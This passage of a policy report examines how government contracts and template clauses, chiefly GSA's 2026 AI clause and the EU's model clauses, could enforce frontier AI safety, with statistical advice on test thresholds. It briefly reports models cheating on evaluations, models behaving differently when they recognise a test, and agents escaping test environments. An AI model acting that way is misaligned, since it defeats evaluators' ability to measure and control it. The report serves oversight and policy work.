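| OpenAI | 2.28 | 1.66 | +0.62 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.73 | +0.28 |
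| Meta | 1.32 | 1.90 | −0.58 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 2.07 | −1.42 |

The comparison shows Meta and xAI lagging behind their competitors, but it cannot detect a weakness common to all the companies. Suppose each company's score is *s* + *e*ᵢ, where *s* is the quality they all share and *e*ᵢ is particular to company *i*. Subtracting the average of the others' scores removes *s*, so if every company became less safe and lost half a point, the last column would not change.

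Frontier developers probably have many weaknesses in common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve companies and identified nine components, such as danger thresholds and conditions for halting development. Each component appears in at least seven of the policies, and the policies of five companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have all nine. The policies still differ in content, and companies with similar policies may not behave similarly. But AISI's tests also suggest shared weaknesses, since AISI could jailbreak every system it tested and found cheating in every model it checked for cheating.

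Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. Yardstick regulation would not penalize any of them for retreating together, because the standard would fall with them.

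Having so few developers makes this worse. With five developers, each makes up a quarter of every competitor's benchmark, while in a group of 101 hospitals each makes up a hundredth. Five companies can also coordinate more easily, or watch one another and do no more than the rest. Shleifer's method can adjust for visible differences between firms, but a regulator that adjusted for three characteristics, such as size, type of product and number of users, would have almost no data left to judge performance.

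A fixed standard avoids the shared-flaw problem, as long as someone other than the developers sets it. Comparing developers can still help the regulator see what is feasible, but for that it needs the best result in the industry instead of the average. Once one company's safeguards have held off an expert for seven hours, a competitor whose product fails in 10 minutes cannot easily claim that nothing better was possible.

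### Findings that can support a decision

A discovered flaw is much firmer evidence than a failure to find one. If AISI shows that a model can complete a cyberattack or that an attacker can get past its filters, the developer can repeat the demonstration, and the finding remains true of that version whatever later tests show. A government could reasonably demand a repair or suspend a sensitive use in response. When testers find nothing, the model may be safe, they may have had too little time, or the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently. A clean result can justify permission for a limited period with continued monitoring, but it can hardly justify a general certificate of safety.

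Capability comparisons are reliable enough for decisions that depend on a large difference. CAISI's evaluation would support a decision not to treat DeepSeek V4 as equal to the newest American models, but not a rule that depended on whether the gap was six months or eight. A public body should repeat any test it relies on whenever the developer changes the model substantially, and publish enough about the computing budget and set-up for others to interpret the score. Even then, turning a score into a contractual threshold requires a separate judgement about how much risk to accept.

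Simple facts about a company are more reliable than grades. Anyone can check that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had published no safety framework by mid-2026, and an official with access to the records could check whether a developer ran a promised test or reported an incident on time. An overall grade combines such facts with guesses about what the graders could not see. No government should trust a developer because of its ranking until a public evaluator can read internal records and question staff, but a very poor grade is a sensible reason to investigate.

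## What safety terms a template contract can hold

Two public bodies have already written template terms for AI contracts. GSA, the US purchasing agency, spent much of 2026 revising its clause 552.239-7001, and the European Commission issued model clauses for public buyers in 2025. Both give the buyer useful rights to information, testing and repair. But GSA mainly wanted to protect government data, and the Commission wanted to protect people affected by a public office's use of AI. Neither text does much to address the severe risks of frontier models.

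### GSA's clause, from March to October 2026

The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out on 6 March and covered contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", a term it did not define. GSA published a revision on 17 June. The two versions differ most in how many purchases they cover and how much control they give the government over the supplier's system.

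| Subject | March draft | June revision |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for AI capabilities on GSA's standing schedule | Any GSA contract under which a language model processes government data, unless the model is incidental or part of a common product such as a word processor |
| Disclosure | All AI systems used, within 30 days of award; test methods and known limitations on request | All language models used, within 120 days of starting work if the contract sets no date; no duty to reveal source code, model weights or trade secrets |
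| Data | Government owns inputs and outputs, and the supplier may not train on them | The same, but the supplier keeps its own earlier material |
| Refusals | The system may not refuse a request because of the supplier's discretionary policies | Removed |
| Change notices | 30 days before a planned change of system; 7 days after finding that a change weakened safety guardrails | Much the same, with more leeway for emergencies |
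| Remedies | Suspension until problems are fixed; the supplier pays decommissioning costs if the government ends the contract over ideological bias | The same, but with written notice, a chance to repair and a cap on the costs |

All versions of GSA's clause let the government run automated tests of the system at any time, using its own benchmarks. The March draft let it keep the test questions secret. In June GSA added an exception to that secrecy for when it acts against a supplier over bias, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). However, the government may test the system only as its staff use it. The March draft gave nobody a right to test a version with reduced safeguards.

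The change notices offer limited protection when a supplier alters an existing model. A supplier must give 30 days' warning before it replaces a model, which leaves time for a new test. But if a change weakens the safeguards on an existing model, the supplier has seven days from identifying the problem to report it. If a supplier loosens a filter on 1 May and notices on 15 May that the model now answers dangerous questions, it could report the problem on 22 May, three weeks after the change, and still comply.

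The March draft also allowed the parties to an individual order to revise several paragraphs, including those on refusals and change notices. An office in a hurry could have agreed to drop the warnings the template was meant to guarantee. The June revision required the contracting officer's written authorisation for any such change.

### A template that weakened safeguards

The March draft's term on refusals would have reduced safety. The draft licensed the government to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" and said the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) discusses the draft in the context of the Pentagon's demand for an "any lawful use" term.

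Suppliers would not have had to retrain a model or alter its weights (the numerical settings that training produces). Read literally, this exemption would have let them keep a refusal trained into the model, but not a separate filter that enforced the company's usage policy. Developers rely on both kinds of protection, and filters are easier to repair when someone finds a way round them.

Government sometimes has a good reason to want fewer refusals. A public laboratory that develops vaccines, for example, may need answers about a pathogen that a developer rightly withholds from the public. But the draft did not limit the term to such offices or exclude dangerous subjects. It would also have applied to an office that used the model to summarise letters, where anyone who stole an employee's password would have gained access to a less protected system.

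A template can therefore spread weaker safeguards as easily as stronger ones. GSA dropped both the broad licence and the ban on refusals in June, after suppliers objected. Here the suppliers' commercial interest in keeping their own policies happened to coincide with safety. A central body can't rely on that when it proposes a safeguard that costs suppliers money.

The data terms may have a similar side effect. They restrict human review of government data to what is strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. This protects confidential work, but developers often look for misuse by examining suspicious conversations. Under a strict reading, their staff could do this only after an incident. A safety template would need to permit some review before an incident, perhaps by security-cleared employees.

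### What industry objected to

Many companies that sell AI to government build their products around a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or another developer. Under the template, they would have to promise things that only the developer can do. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), submitted in August for an association of federal suppliers, argue that such companies cannot guarantee a model's neutrality or stop its developer from reviewing conversations. The comments add that these companies cannot force the developer to reveal whether it configured the model to satisfy a foreign law.

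The Coalition wanted to excuse a supplier when the developer refuses to cooperate. That would be fair to the supplier, but nobody would be responsible for meeting the term. If the supplier stays liable, it may pay damages for a decision it could not influence, while the developer changes nothing. A central body could avoid this choice by making one agreement directly with each frontier developer and having every supplier's contract refer to it.

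The June revision gave the government ownership of the model's outputs even when they drew on the supplier's own material. The Coalition feared that a company's methods and reference documents would become government property just because a model had used them in an answer. PSC, another association of contractors, welcomed the clearer protection for suppliers' intellectual property but thought the duties on developers of open-weight models were unworkable (PSC, 2026). The developer of such a model may not know that a government supplier is using it.

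Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the "unbiased AI principles" from a 2025 executive order, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The June revision required suppliers to ensure that a model was truthful, neutral and free of "ideological dogma". It also removed the March draft's allowance for suppliers that had made "commercial efforts" to comply.

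In the March draft, the supplier had to pay the cost of removing the system only if it breached the principles, which were the administration's political priority. This was the draft's most specific financial remedy. A developer that concealed a dangerous capability would not have owed the money unless it had also breached the principles.

### The clause now in force

GSA issued the final clause on 28 September 2026. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the clause applies only if a language model is a material feature of the purchase and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. The clause drops out of a contract automatically if the supplier uses AI only in its own back office. The supplier must report security incidents within 72 hours, but only those that may affect government data.

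GSA replaced most of the language on bias with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that Tillipman, the procurement lawyer who criticised regulation by contract, responded to the change with "Hallelujah". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still objects to the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", because officials could interpret the phrase as they liked.

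The power to suspend became broader, since the June draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier dealt with performance issues. The supplier's financial liability was reduced, and FedScoop reports that its share of decommissioning costs cannot exceed 25 per cent of the affected order. The maximum on a $2 million order is therefore $500,000, which would hardly influence a frontier developer.

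GSA could still rescind the clause without going to Congress. It scheduled an update for 6 November that would add the clause to its standing schedule of contracts, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

### The European model clauses

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) cover systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as some tools for deciding who receives a public benefit. A light version covers systems outside that class. Using the clauses is voluntary. A buyer attaches the high-risk text as a schedule to a larger agreement. The Commission calls that text a working document, not its official position, and leaves full responsibility with whoever uses it.

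The high-risk version follows the system from development to the end of the contract:

- **Before delivery**, the supplier identifies risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, tests the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and hands over technical documents. The buyer may require a test in its own offices.
- **During use**, the system keeps logs, and trained staff must be able to override its outputs or stop it. The supplier maintains a quality management system and corrects any failure to meet the clauses immediately.
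- **After a substantial modification**, the supplier assesses the system again and updates the documents.
- **In an audit**, the buyer may interview the supplier's staff and visit its premises. It may do this once a year and after any substantial modification, and may publish the conclusions.

The audit right is much stronger than anything in GSA's March draft, which focused on documents and automated tests. An auditor who can question staff might learn that a company skipped a test or ignored a bad result. If the audit finds a failure, the buyer sets a reasonable deadline for fixing it, and a supplier that misses the deadline is in default. But the buyer pays for any outside auditor and usually reimburses the supplier's costs too, so a small office may rarely use the right.

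The supplier itself decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and performs the assessment before delivery. A change counts as substantial only if it was not planned in that assessment and either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The supplier could therefore avoid a new assessment by concluding that a change affected neither, even though the purpose of a new assessment is to check this.

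The buyer also has to write the hardest parts of the text. The accuracy annex consists of one instruction, to describe the required levels. The security annex names some kinds of attack but leaves the buyer to list the measures against them. The template gives an office without AI specialists a sound structure but little help in setting the numbers.

Article 25 of the AI Act provides for another set of terms, which could apply more directly to frontier developers. A company that makes a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its component suppliers, covering the information, technical access and help it needs to comply with the Act. The AI Office may, but does not have to, develop and recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements. If a software company built a hospital triage tool on a frontier model, for example, the terms could govern its dealings with the model's developer,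 even if the developer sold nothing to the state. But their purpose would be to make the tool lawful, which is a much narrower aim than making the developer safe.

### Terms for severe risks

Neither GSA's March draft nor the European high-risk clauses mention biological weapons, a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, or loss of control over an AI system. GSA's later changes mostly narrowed the clause further towards data. In June, GSA changed the clause's title from safeguarding AI systems to safeguarding data within language models.

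The European clauses could cover some severe harms, since they require the supplier to consider risks to health and safety. But they tie those risks to the buyer's intended purpose and to foreseeable misuse of the system it bought. If a city buys a tool that schedules waste collection, the supplier has to consider what happens when the schedule is wrong, but has no clear duty to consider whether another customer could use the same underlying model to design a pathogen.

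A safety template would have to add at least seven terms. Parts of most of them already exist.

| Term | GSA's clause | European high-risk clauses | What a safety template would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for testing | Automated tests of the product at any time | Tests before delivery; yearly audit | Versions with reduced safeguards, and models used in-house |
| Notice of material changes | 30 days before replacing a model; 7 days to report weaker guardrails | New documents after a substantial modification | Notice before a planned weakening, sent to the central evaluator too |
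| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours if government data may be affected | A reporting procedure, with no fixed deadline | Serious incidents anywhere in the company |
| Trigger for retesting | The government may retest when it wishes | The supplier reassesses after a substantial modification | A list of events that require an independent test |
| Suspension | At any time, for government use | No express right | A way to stop other dangerous uses |
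| Remedy before harm | Suspension | Repair by a deadline, then default | No deployment until the model passes |
| Rule for updating | GSA can revise the clause and modify existing contracts | No rule for signed contracts | Regular revision that keeps a minimum standard |

Wider incident reporting would add little burden and give the evaluator a lot of information. Several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened when agents escaped from test environments, with no government data involved. Under GSA's final clause, a developer would not have to tell its public-sector customers about such an event. A safety template should require a report when a model takes unauthorised action against outsiders, when someone steals its weights, or when an attacker gets past its safeguards on a dangerous subject, whoever the customer was.

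A template should require retesting after events that an outsider can verify, such as a change to the model's weights. A model can also become more dangerous if the developer gives it internet access, removes a filter or lets it use ten times as much computation on each task. The template could name these changes and also require retesting at a fixed interval, such as every six months, because outsiders discover better ways to use an unchanged model. It would have to exempt trivial updates, such as spelling corrections, so that the evaluator doesn't waste time on them.

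Most contract remedies compensate for a loss after it happens. They are nearly useless against a catastrophe, because the developer could not pay for the damage and most victims would be outside the contract. A better term bars the developer from supplying a model until it has passed an independent test, and withdraws permission automatically if the developer fails to report a change. The buyer then does not have to prove that harm is coming.

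The buyer can easily enforce such a condition for its own use of a model, but not for anyone else's. A template could also include a developer's promise not to release a failing model to anyone, and the government could ask a court to order the developer to keep it. However, a developer would demand a high price for this promise, and a court might award damages instead.

The updating rule has to handle tests that go out of date within months. The contract could set out the legal duties and leave the tests to a separate schedule, which the central body revises twice a year. The March draft similarly required suppliers to carry out new White House directives on AI during the contract when the government asked. But that would have obliged them to accept whatever a future administration decided, including weaker safeguards. A safety template could instead fix a minimum that no revision may lower,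 give developers notice of a new test, and let them leave the contract if compliance became too expensive.

### Where a supplier saves money

Even a template with all seven terms would leave much to the developer. Economists call a contract incomplete when the parties cannot describe in advance, in terms a court could check, everything they want done. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) analyses how a private supplier behaves when a public contract has such gaps, with prisons as the main example. A contract can specify the size of a cell and the number of meals, but how well a guard should calm a fight is much harder to specify. A prison company can therefore save money by hiring cheaper guards with less training, without breaking any term.

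In their model, a supplier chooses how much effort *e* to spend on cutting costs and how much effort *i* to spend on improving quality. Cost-cutting saves *c*(*e*) but does harm worth *b*(*e*), while improvements bring a benefit *β*(*i*). The best choice for society as a whole maximises

*c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) + *β*(*i*) − *e* − *i*

A supplier on a fixed price keeps all its savings and bears none of the harm. To be paid for an improvement it must renegotiate with the government, and the model assumes that the two sides split the gain equally. The supplier therefore maximises

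*c*(*e*) + ½*β*(*i*) − *e* − *i*

The supplier ignores the harm its cost cuts cause and counts only half the benefit of improvements, so it cuts costs too much and improves quality too little.

Some invented figures show how large the effect can be. Suppose that spending *e* on cutting costs saves the supplier *c*(*e*) = 4√*e* and does *b*(*e*) = 2√*e* of harm, all in millions of dollars. If the supplier spends $1 million, it saves $4 million and does $2 million of harm, so society gains $1 million after the spending is subtracted, which is the most it can gain. But the supplier earns the most by spending $4 million. It then saves $8 million and does $4 million of harm, so society gains nothing, while the supplier's own profit rises from $3 million to $4 million.

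Frontier developers have many opportunities of this kind. A contract can require a test for biological misuse before each release, and an official can check that the test took place, but the contract can hardly specify how inventive the testers must be. A company could meet the term by giving two junior employees a week, even if a skilled team would have found a serious flaw in two months. It could also hire fewer people to review suspicious activity, or cut an investigation short to avoid delaying a launch. GSA's final clause uses phrases such as "reasonable efforts" and "best efforts" for duties that GSA could not specify, and these are the duties a supplier can most easily skimp on.

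More detail only partly solves the problem. If the template required at least ten testers, the developer could hire less experienced ones. If it also required experience, the developer could give them less computing power. The theory does exaggerate the problem for AI in one respect, because developers suffer from their own accidents, which can lose them customers, bring lawsuits or provoke stricter laws. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny recognise that competition and concern for reputation can restrain a supplier. But those pressures work best on faults that customers notice, and customers may not notice a neglected safeguard until someone exploits it.

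The template can settle who decides matters the text does not cover. A right to suspend the system at any time applies even if the drafter did not foresee the reason for using it. A right to run secret tests gives the developer less opportunity to prepare for the test and neglect everything else, and an auditor who may interview any employee can ask about shortcuts that nobody thought to prohibit. Such terms are usually more useful than additional duties. But officials could abuse the discretion these terms give them, so the contract should require written reasons and a quick independent review.

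### Drafting a numerical threshold

Both sides can check a number, so a numerical limit may seem the best way to close a gap. In an invented example, a template forbids deployment if a model completes 20 per cent or more of a set of dangerous tasks. An evaluator runs 100 tasks and the model completes 15. The developer will naturally argue that it may deploy because 15 is less than 20.

If the clause refers only to those 100 tasks, attempted once, the developer is right. But the government wants to know how often the model would succeed at dangerous tasks of that kind in general, and the 100 are a sample. The Wilson interval, a standard method for estimating a proportion, gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well:

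(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of tasks and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence.

| Tasks | Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval | Is a rate below 20% established? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 15% | about 9% to 23% | No |
| 400 | 60 | 15% | about 12% to 19% | Yes |

The first test does not prove compliance, because a model with a true rate of 22 per cent could easily complete only 15 tasks out of 100. The second test found the same rate but included enough tasks to rule out a true rate of 20 per cent.

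The clause must therefore assign the burden of proof. If the developer has to show that the rate is below 20 per cent, its model may complete no more than 12 tasks out of 100. If the government has to show that the rate is above 20 per cent, the model must complete at least 28. Any result from 13 to 27 is inconclusive, so whichever side bears the burden loses. With 400 tasks, the inconclusive range shrinks to between 65 and 95 successes, or roughly 16 to 24 per cent. For a severe risk, the developer should bear the burden because it wants to deploy the model and can pay for a larger test.

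The clause should count every attempt and combine the results, because a developer that may take several tests and report only the best is more likely to pass by chance. A model whose true rate is exactly 20 per cent has about a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a single test by completing 12 or fewer tasks out of 100. With five separate tests, the chance of at least one pass rises to about 12 per cent. The clause should also require tasks that differ from one another, because 400 slight variations on ten problems provide much less evidence than 400 separate problems.

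This statistical care is no help if the testers fail to bring out the model's full capability. A gain like the one AISI got from better scaffolding would move this model from 15 per cent to almost 25, well over the limit. The template should let the central evaluator choose the tools and the computing budget, and should set a minimum for both.

A good threshold clause would specify the class of tasks, the minimum sample size, the confidence level and the burden of proof, while the evaluator keeps the specific tasks secret and replaces them regularly. The clause would also specify what happens after an inconclusive result. For example, the developer could keep the model in a restricted trial while the evaluator runs another 300 tasks.

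## Whether other bodies can administer a contract they did not write

An office that signs a template contract then has to administer it for months or years. The official responsible may also manage contracts for vehicles or cleaning, and has probably never tested an AI model. Officials in American cities and in British hospitals and schools have been in a similar position. Their experience suggests that such officials can run much of a contract if someone else has told them what counts as a failure, but struggle when they have to work it out alone.

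### The work after signature

| Step | What a trained contract manager can do | What needs technical judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Check the evidence | See whether every report arrived on time and is complete | Decide whether a test was fair and its result good enough |
| Notice a change in the model | Log the supplier's notices and run a fixed set of questions | Write the questions and explain a different result |
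| Order a retest | Send the order when an event listed in the contract occurs | Choose the tests and spot a risky change that is not on the list |
| Find a breach | Establish that a deadline passed or a document is missing | Decide whether a safeguard has become materially weaker |
| Demand a cure | Send the notice, set a deadline and withhold payment | Judge whether the repair works |
| End the contract | Follow the procedure and arrange a replacement | Advise how dangerous it is to keep using the system meanwhile |

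GSA's clause on language models already creates work of both kinds. MeriTalk reports that after a security incident that may affect government data, the supplier must send daily updates until it resolves the problem. A contract manager can easily check that an update arrived each day, but may have to take the supplier's word that the incident is over. The system must also give administrators an audit trail that summarises its recorded steps, which helps only if the person reading it knows what to look for.

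The clause's seven-day notice covers a "material change that materially increases" bias or reduces safety guardrails, according to FedScoop. The supplier first judges whether a change is material. If no notice arrives, the contract manager can't tell whether the model stayed the same or the supplier thought a change too small to report.

A central evaluator could turn some of this judgement into a routine. Suppose it gives every office 200 questions that a model should refuse, and the model refuses 190 of them when the contract begins. Each office repeats the test monthly and calls the evaluator if the model refuses fewer than 180. A model with a true refusal rate of 95 per cent would fall that low by chance only about once in a thousand checks. If the true rate had dropped to 85 per cent, each check would have about a 97 per cent chance of detecting the change.

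This check needs a specialist to design it, but a clerk could run it. The check would usually miss a fall from 95 to 92 per cent, and the evaluator would have to replace the questions regularly in case the developer trained the model on them.

### What suppliers tell local governments

More than 600 American public bodies belong to the GovAI Coalition, which state and local governments formed in 2023 to share practical tools for governing AI. Its standard questionnaire, the AI FactSheet, has 23 open questions for suppliers about a system's purpose, training data, performance and oversight. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed forms on a three-point scale and interviewed 19 people, nine from suppliers and ten from public bodies.

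Suppliers were best at explaining their products' intended use and its limits, for which 16 of the 39 forms got the top mark. For training data, 22 forms got the lowest mark, often because the supplier used a phrase that could describe almost any system, such as "diverse, open-source datasets". Suppliers gave no performance results in 21 forms, and in 18 of those they named a measure without giving a figure.

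The figures that suppliers did give were hard to use. One reported 90 per cent accuracy "based on internal testing", and others described their test data only as internal or proprietary. No supplier reported a result on a public dataset, so officials could not compare products. Some answered the performance question with a sales claim, such as cutting the time needed to write a report by 70 to 90 per cent.

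Suppliers said little because they feared that competitors would obtain their answers through public records laws, and because many had built their products on another company's model and did not know how that company had trained it. Some suggested adding standard answers for the most common underlying models. A central evaluator could supply those answers from its own tests, so each supplier would have to describe only what it had added.

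Some public bodies used the forms to learn what products were on offer, since the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry. Others tried to judge quality, found too little information, and relied on general certificates of good security practice instead. Officials also asked further questions when answers were vague, which worked better. One privacy specialist said a supplier had given an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the city not to use the form to catch it out.

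The coalition mostly checks forms for completeness, not accuracy. Kuehnert and colleagues advise it not to base a quality certificate on the forms alone, and suggest adding independent audits, pilots or tests. Their evidence comes from voluntary, public answers, mostly from small firms, so a contract with a right to audit should produce more information. But officials would still have to interpret that information, and both groups of interviewees acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise.

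### Seven cities that buy AI

For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities could not develop AI themselves. A privacy specialist in one of the larger cities said that her department asked suppliers for accuracy statistics but had nobody who could say what figure was acceptable. Existing guidance deliberately left such thresholds to each city.

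Cities acquire many AI systems without negotiating a contract. An employee can often buy a cheap subscription with a government purchasing card, accept a donated system or use a free one. A city may also "piggyback" on a contract that another government has signed, usually without reopening its terms. Suppliers also add AI features to software that the city already uses. In some cities, the staff responsible for AI did not know which systems their colleagues had. Cities that used the coalition's standard contract addendum mostly picked the terms they considered most important.

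Suppliers often provided no evaluation after a system went into use. Four interviewees described testing systems themselves, and seven thought testing was the supplier's job. One city wanted to know whether its gunshot detection system still worked, but the supplier shared no results and gave no advice on how to measure them, so staff created their own measures.

Officials' knowledge was of little use without the authority to block a purchase. In a city that required an AI review before any purchase, an IT director rejected a product because the supplier called basic performance information proprietary. Elsewhere, reviewers could only advise, and purchases went ahead despite their objections. Cities also found it hard to drop a supplier whose AI was built into software they depended on, though one city did stop paying for Zoom because of its AI notetaker.

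These interviews are more than two years old, and some cities have since acquired better tools. But most of the seven cities were medium-sized or large, and employees of smaller cities felt less prepared and knew less about where to get help. The average local government is therefore probably in a worse position than this sample suggests.

### Testing methods for federal agencies

The March 2026 agreement between CAISI (now CAISSI) and GSA is meant to give federal offices the help that those cities lacked. According to GSA, CAISI agreed to supply tools and advice so that GSA can choose suitable benchmarks, interpret the scores and test models on real federal work. NIST says the plans also include tools for agencies to measure a system's performance after deployment, so the agreement covers part of contract administration as well as the initial purchase.

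There is little public evidence of what the agreement between GSA and NIST has produced. GSA did not respond to questions about its current tests, its scoring rubric or whether it would publish the results, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. In July, NIST announced a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in certain areas, according to Kelley (2026) in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. It is unclear whether the platform is related to the agreement.

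Agencies can at least repeat tests on USAi, GSA's platform for trying out models. Its dashboard shows how well a model performs particular tasks and how likely it is to reveal information it should withhold. However, GSA has not recommended how often to retest. Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, said that general advice would be "kind of a platitude" until GSA understood an agency's exact use, according to FedScoop's *GSA touts federal AI adoption despite unanswered ROI questions*. Whitman has a point, but an agency without specialists may never retest. GSA could set a default interval, such as three months, and let agencies change it if they give a reason.

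GSA has since moved towards doing more of the work itself. FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026) reports that in October GSA was turning USAi into a paid service and aimed to handle acquisition and testing issues for the agencies. Many offices will find this more useful than a checklist. But it does not help cities, because USAi serves the federal workforce. GSA also still does not decide whether a supplier has broken another agency's contract.

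### The British Treasury's standard contracts

Britain has tested this division of work on a large scale. Under the private finance initiative (PFI), which ran from the early 1990s until 2018, companies financed, built and maintained schools, hospitals and roads, and public bodies paid them over 25 to 30 years. The Treasury began publishing standard terms in 1999, but the hospital trust, council or department that signed a contract had to manage it.

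The Treasury tightly controlled changes to its text. Kok and Long's *Treasury taskforce guidelines on the standardisation of PFI contracts* reports that the first edition warned buyers against "cherry picking" its advice. In *STANDARDISATION OF PFI CONTRACTS* (2004), HM Treasury promised rigorous enforcement of the third edition and expected it to make procurement quicker and cheaper. Buyers needed central approval to depart from the text, and Partnerships UK's *Standardisation and Market Support* lists such approvals among the matters on which Partnerships UK assisted the Treasury. Local Government Lawyer describes the approval process as time-consuming even when the change concerned a single project.

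When the fourth edition of the standard text appeared in 2007, the law firm CMS reported research that found that parties to operating projects rarely followed the existing procedure for changing a service, which they considered inflexible and too complicated. The new edition, published eight years after the first, replaced that procedure with a protocol that treats different types of change differently. A body maintaining a template for AI would need to learn from the template's users much faster, since the models it covers may last only months.

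The best evidence on local management comes from the National Audit Office's *Managing PFI assets and services as contracts end* (2020). The office, which audits public spending for Parliament, surveyed 107 English contracts that had expired or would expire within seven years, and received 75 responses. It found widespread gaps in basic monitoring:

- About 30 per cent of respondents did not monitor annual spending on maintenance, and half did not keep a register of the assets.
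- About 35 per cent said that their rights of access were too weak for adequate monitoring.
- About 55 per cent needed to know more about the condition of their buildings or equipment.
- About 25 per cent lacked the skills to manage the end of the contract, and 60 per cent planned to hire consultants.

Of the nine respondents whose contracts had already ended, four were unhappy with the condition of what they got back.

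These results exaggerate the failings of standard contracts, because the survey looked at the oldest contracts. Based on the National Audit Office's estimates, 44 of the 95 surveyed contracts for which it had data (46 per cent) were older than the Treasury's standard text, compared with only 13 per cent of all 571 English contracts. Better drafting could have fixed the weak access rights, but it could not have ensured that councils kept a register.

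PFI also relied on companies to monitor their own performance and report it to the public body, which was supposed to check. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Government's use of private finance for infrastructure* (2025), this self-monitoring rarely happened. An AI contract that depends on the supplier's own reports would risk the same problem, and the public body would find it harder to notice because a weakened safeguard is less visible than a leaking school roof.

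Companies also had more experience than the public bodies they dealt with. Across the UK, 328 authorities were responsible for PFI contracts, and 182 of them had only one. The ten largest investors owned more than half of the contracts. A hospital trust might manage the end of such a contract once, while the company's advisers had done it many times. The imbalance would be greater in AI, with thousands of public offices and about five frontier developers. Highways England, which managed several road contracts, did better than most. It started preparing seven or eight years before the contracts ended, and agreed with the companies on what unclear clauses meant before disputes arose.

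The public bodies' main penalty was often too small. About 35 per cent of respondents relied mainly on withholding part of the monthly payment to make a company carry out repairs. Suppose a repair costs £500,000 and the authority can withhold £20,000 a month for the last year of the contract. A company that does nothing loses £240,000 in payments but avoids the cost of the repair, so it is £260,000 better off. An official who asks an AI supplier to fix a breach would have the same difficulty if the fix cost more than the penalty.

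Central help existed but came late and mostly on request. HM Treasury's *Making savings in operational PFI contracts* drew on the experience of a central taskforce for contracts already in operation. In 2020, the National Audit Office found that departments tended to wait for authorities to ask for help and did not seek out those most at risk. It recommended considering a central pool of lawyers and surveyors. Five years later, the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA), which advises public bodies on such projects, had 60 outside experts available. The Public Accounts Committee still thought NISTA's guidance was a lot for authorities to digest, since many had no skilled contract manager, and it wanted specialists on call.

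The Treasury's template probably saved many public bodies from bad terms, but they still needed qualified staff to enforce their contracts. The National Audit Office's *Lessons learned* (2025) links a shortage of such staff to poor scrutiny and oversight. In March 2026, 27 years after the first standard text, NISTA (2026) published a guide that explains to contract managers what a PFI contract is. It warns them to always check the payment calculations, because mistakes can lead to large overpayments.

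### FedRAMP's shared assessments

The American government has tried centralising the assessment too. FedRAMP, which dates from 2011, lets federal agencies share one security assessment of a cloud service. In the traditional process, an accredited private assessor examined the service, one agency sponsored it, and FedRAMP's office at GSA reviewed the file. Other agencies could then reuse the assessment, but each still had to decide whether to accept the remaining risk and monitor the provider's later security reports.

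This removes a lot of duplicate work. If 50 agencies want the same service and a full assessment takes 1,000 hours, separate assessments would take 50,000 hours. One shared assessment plus 40 hours of local review at each agency would take 3,000 hours. Congress strengthened the system in 2022 by telling agencies to presume that an existing FedRAMP assessment is adequate.

In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that 15 of the 24 large agencies it surveyed sometimes bypassed the shared process and used cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorised. One reason to avoid the process was that it was slow. A provider needed a sponsoring agency before it could start and might then wait more than a year for the final review. This wait could keep a small company with a good product out of the federal market.

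In March 2025 GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the written evidence with automated checks and lets a provider apply without a sponsor. That summer GSA reported that it had authorised 114 services so far that fiscal year, more than twice the previous year's total, and that the final review now took about five weeks. A central body can evidently clear a backlog, but faster approval is an improvement only if the automated checks find the same faults as reviews of written evidence.

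GSA's new clause for AI contracts lets a supplier use existing FedRAMP documents to help show that it has vetted its subcontractors, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). This avoids examining the same security controls twice. But those documents concern how well a service protects data, and a contract manager could easily mistake them for evidence that a model refuses dangerous requests.

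### How much to leave to local officials

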